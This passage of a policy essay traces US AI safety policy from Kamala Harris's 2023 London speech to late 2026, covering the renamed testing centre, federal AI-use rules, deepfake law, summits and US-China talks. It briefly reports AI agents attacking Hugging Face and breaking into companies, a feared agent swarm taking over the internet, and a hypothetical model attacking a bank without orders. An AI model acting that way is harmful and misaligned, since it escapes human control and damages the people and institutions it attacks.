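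The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His department said the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would remain industry's main contact for testing.

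This is the clearest case of a safeguard surviving under another name. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote that CAISI had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for the same three dangers, and traced the process to the Biden administration. This continuity preserved staff, contacts and methods that Trump's June order could draw on. But the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that someone can already show in a laboratory, such as a model's ability to find software flaws, over warnings about what a future system might do.

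Harris's definition may have made the name "AI safety" harder to keep. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* uses the term about as broadly as she did, covering both résumé software that penalizes the word "women" and AI-engineered pathogens. It notes that the term and its diversity-related topics have become politically contentious since 2025. Once a government opposed to diversity policy took office, a label that covered both subjects could become a liability for work on pathogens. There is no direct evidence that Lutnick dropped "safety" for this reason, though, and the administration's dislike of regulation would be enough to explain it.

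By late 2026 the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press reported that November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent institute, was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it might examine, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

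The White House was meanwhile taking closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier, and that three of the centre's senior staff were to move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre would soften its findings to please technology companies, while others thought that closeness to Trump might bring it more influence and money.

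Both are possible, but the end of publication strengthens the critics' case. A test can inform a president privately, but it gives hospitals and foreign governments no reason to trust a model if they cannot see the result. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) reported that participants in a dialogue on that summer's international AI meetings generally saw a need for independent evaluation beyond what safety institutes provide.

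### Rules for the government's own use of AI

The binding part of Harris's position on present harms took effect in March 2024, when OMB completed the rules she had released in draft in London. In a briefing published by the White House, she called the rules a "follow up" to her presentation in Britain and announced three requirements for agencies. They had to verify that their AI tools did not endanger people's rights or safety, publish a yearly list of their AI systems with the risks and how they managed them, and appoint a chief AI officer. For example, she said, a veterans' hospital that wanted to use AI to help diagnose patients would first have to show that the AI did not produce racially biased diagnoses.

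OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply the main precautions or stop using the systems covered, with some exceptions. Agencies therefore had less than two months under the full rules before Trump took office, which is too short a time to judge whether the rules prevented much harm.

In April 2025 OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which uses a single category of "high-impact" AI instead of separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories. The new category covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, health, or access to things such as housing and government services. Agencies must still test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, keep trained people in charge of it, and offer a way to appeal. Chief AI officers and the yearly lists also remained.

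The memorandum no longer expressly required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. Harris's veterans' hospital would still have to test a diagnostic tool and follow anti-discrimination law, but the memorandum would no longer specifically require it to rule out racial bias. An agency that tested only average accuracy could miss that a tool worked well for most patients but badly for a minority.

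So much survived partly because both sides had supported rules like these. In December 2020, during his first term, Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in the federal government that told agencies to list their uses of AI. Neil Chilson, who had attacked Biden's order before Congress, also thought the rules for agencies were the part with the strongest legal basis. But because Biden had bound agencies without Congress, Trump was able to rewrite the rules just as easily, and a later president could do so again.

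### Discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes

Trump's action plan appeared on 23 July 2025. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes its three aims as faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership abroad, all to win an "AI race". The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its January 2023 risk management framework, which had described a broad range of AI harms before Harris did. But the plan kept much of the work on catastrophic misuse. It called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen customers, a funding condition that Biden's order had also used.

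The plan also supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which is relevant to loss of control. The administration therefore preserved some of the work associated with AI safety. It fairly consistently kept what it could describe as security or reliable technology and removed what it associated with diversity policy or the policing of speech.

On the same day, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed agencies to buy only large language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called this his most notable AI regulation to date. Like Biden, Trump used government purchasing to act against bias in AI. But Biden was concerned about software that treated people unfairly because of characteristics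 such as race, while Trump was concerned about chatbots that distorted their answers to promote an ideology. These are separate problems, and a serious test of a model could check for both.

Besides withdrawing federal support, the administration opposed some state efforts to fill the gap. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. If the older man in Harris's example who lost his health plan had a private insurer, rules on federal agencies would not have covered it, and a state law would have been one of his more plausible protections.

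Federal policy on deepfakes, by contrast, became stricter. Obernolte told a Las Vegas conference in March 2025 that intimate images shared without consent were "low-hanging fruit" on which both parties might agree. Two months later Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers almost exactly the case Harris described in London, of a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfake photographs. Biden's order had provided only for reports and guidance on such abuse.

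Efforts to prevent facial recognition errors like the one that put the young father in prison fared less well. In December 2024, the Justice Department delivered the report on AI in criminal justice that Biden had requested, but city police departments were free to ignore its recommendations. The OMB rules still apply when a federal agency makes the match. The administration regarded most official work on disinformation as censorship and ended or discouraged it.

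Present harms thus kept political support where the victim was easy to identify and the remedy did not depend on comparing racial or other groups. This pattern is rough and rests on only a few cases, but it suggests that opponents objected less to the idea that AI hurts people now than to what Biden's officials meant by equity and disinformation.

### What American officials said abroad

Harris's message had its greatest diplomatic success in March 2024, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on AI without a vote. More than 120 countries joined as sponsors. The resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and affirmed that people have the same human rights online and offline. It did not cover military uses or mention human extinction. Its general language helps explain the consensus, since China and the United States could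 both endorse it without changing any law.

The Biden administration continued to address extreme dangers after the summit. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled this as the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security, though he acknowledged that the point might sound easy to agree on. It was a written statement by both powers about a danger on the scale of nuclear war, which the Bletchley Park summit had not produced.

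J. D. Vance, Harris's successor as vice president, took a very different position at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, part of the series Britain had begun. He said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

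Harris and Vance both told a foreign audience that the host's agenda was mistaken, and both presented American policy as the better model. Harris wanted AI safety to include discrimination and disinformation, while Vance wanted the meeting he addressed to stop focusing on safety, though he warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments and promised to protect American technology from theft. He treated foreign rivals, censorship and overregulation as the main dangers. Neither vice president discussed how people might lose control of an AI system.

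The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which referred to human rights and gender equality and promised to address risks to "the integrity of information". Britain also refused, saying the text did too little on global governance and national security. The US administration had changed since 2023, when it thought Britain's agenda too narrow, and the new one thought the Paris statement too broad. Britain was still asking for more attention to security.

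Washington kept to this position at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation and said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States did endorse the closing declaration, evidently because it was worded generally and relied on voluntary measures rather than international supervision.

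The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported that month that six countries and ten companies had signed, including the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but that the United States had not.

### From "hoax" to "a little bit careful"

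By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for more government oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face, and feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. According to the Associated Press, Sam Altman agreed that the pace of development needed to be managed and wanted the government's help with international coordination. Both had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but now they could also cite an actual attack.

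Trump answered on 14 September that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he mocked the idea of robots marching into cities and compared the fear to warnings about climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and that only China was pleased by the campaign against AI. Nobody in Biden's administration had publicly denied the danger like this in 2023, and even the least committed spokespeople had only avoided the question.

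His argument about China is a serious one, because limits that only Americans obey could leave a rival ahead. That is a reason to seek a joint agreement or design the limits carefully, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. He also asks why business leaders would request regulation that might ruin them. They might hope to keep out smaller competitors, or they might be frightened.

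The president's policy was less dismissive than his posts. In the same month he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, though the administration did not explain how it would check compliance. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. The White House also told the Associated Press that he had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

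In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. These statements are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary promises and tests. They are hard to reconcile with the view that every serious danger is a hoax, though they do not amount to accepting the extinction warning.

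The task force took its name from another September order, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Some agencies kept using the old term. On 13 November, when a reporter asked whether AI might have caused a failure that had grounded all flights in the country, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, paused to correct the wording to "SI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

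The new name makes it harder to talk about risk, because if "super intelligence" includes spam filters, officials need another term for a system that could outwit its makers. Harris had stretched "existential" to cover a cancelled health plan, and Trump stretched another word from the extinction debate much further, though he meant it as praise. On 4 December he defended the term by saying that AI was "not artificial, it's super", then added that it might sometimes be too super and "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The remark was mild, but it concerned the power of the technology itself, which he had called harmless in September.

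#### Talks with China

The most substantial change of 2026 may have been diplomatic. After a summit with Xi in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could help if, for example, an American model attacked a Chinese bank without orders from anyone in the United States, and Beijing needed to know quickly whether the attack was an act of war.

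Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. As the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December, Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

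If Bessent was right, the understanding is much broader than Biden's 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because both governments put the 2024 commitment in writing, whereas either can deny or reinterpret what was said in Shenzhen. Securitization theory still gives a reason to take the talks seriously. Nathan Sears argued that action against threats to humanity depends on whether the great powers agree about them. In these talks, the two most important powers were discussing human control of AI while one of their presidents was publicly calling the larger fear a hoax.

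### What Harris said later

Harris returned to AI policy in March 2025, a month after Vance's speech, at the Las Vegas conference where Obernolte also spoke. She called the choice between innovation and safety "an absolute false choice", the phrase she had used in London and, before that, at her meeting with advocacy groups. She said that much of the technology industry had come to see government only as an obstacle, and that some people in it doubted whether government mattered at all. She proposed that both sides repair the relationship, a softer message than her 2023 warning about companies that put profit before their customers.

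Harris made her fullest later statement on 14 October 2026 at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul. She said "the window is shutting" on safeguards and named cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons, and systems escaping human control as existential dangers that needed immediate action. The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that she also urged the United States to work with China on international rules, despite their rivalry.

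This list is very close to the agenda that Britain had set for Bletchley Park. It includes loss of control, which she had left out in 2023, and the reports of her remarks don't mention biased algorithms, wrongful arrests or deepfakes. A short news report is weak evidence that she had abandoned those concerns, since reporters may have left them out as less newsworthy. But she seems to have stopped using "existential" for harms to individuals, at least in the passage that reporters chose, though she still applied it loosely to cyberattacks, as she had in London.

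She also appears to want stronger remedies than she did in London, where she asked for legislation and common international norms but not a treaty. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026) reports that she proposed a federal oversight body and a treaty on AI development. It also cites a Forbes report that she compared the task with past efforts to regulate nuclear technology and wanted global standards for testing and transparency.

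Harris may have changed her emphasis for several reasons. AI agents had by then broken into real companies, which made loss of control easier to explain to voters than it had been in 2023. She was campaigning for Democrats in the midterm elections and had not ruled out running for president in 2028, and Trump's "hoax" posts a month earlier had given her an obvious contrast. On dialogue with China, the policy difference was smaller than the rhetoric suggested, since the administration had already announced its own talks.

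In Seoul she predicted that Democrats would win the House of Representatives and had a very good chance of taking the Senate. They won both in November. Transformer judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.
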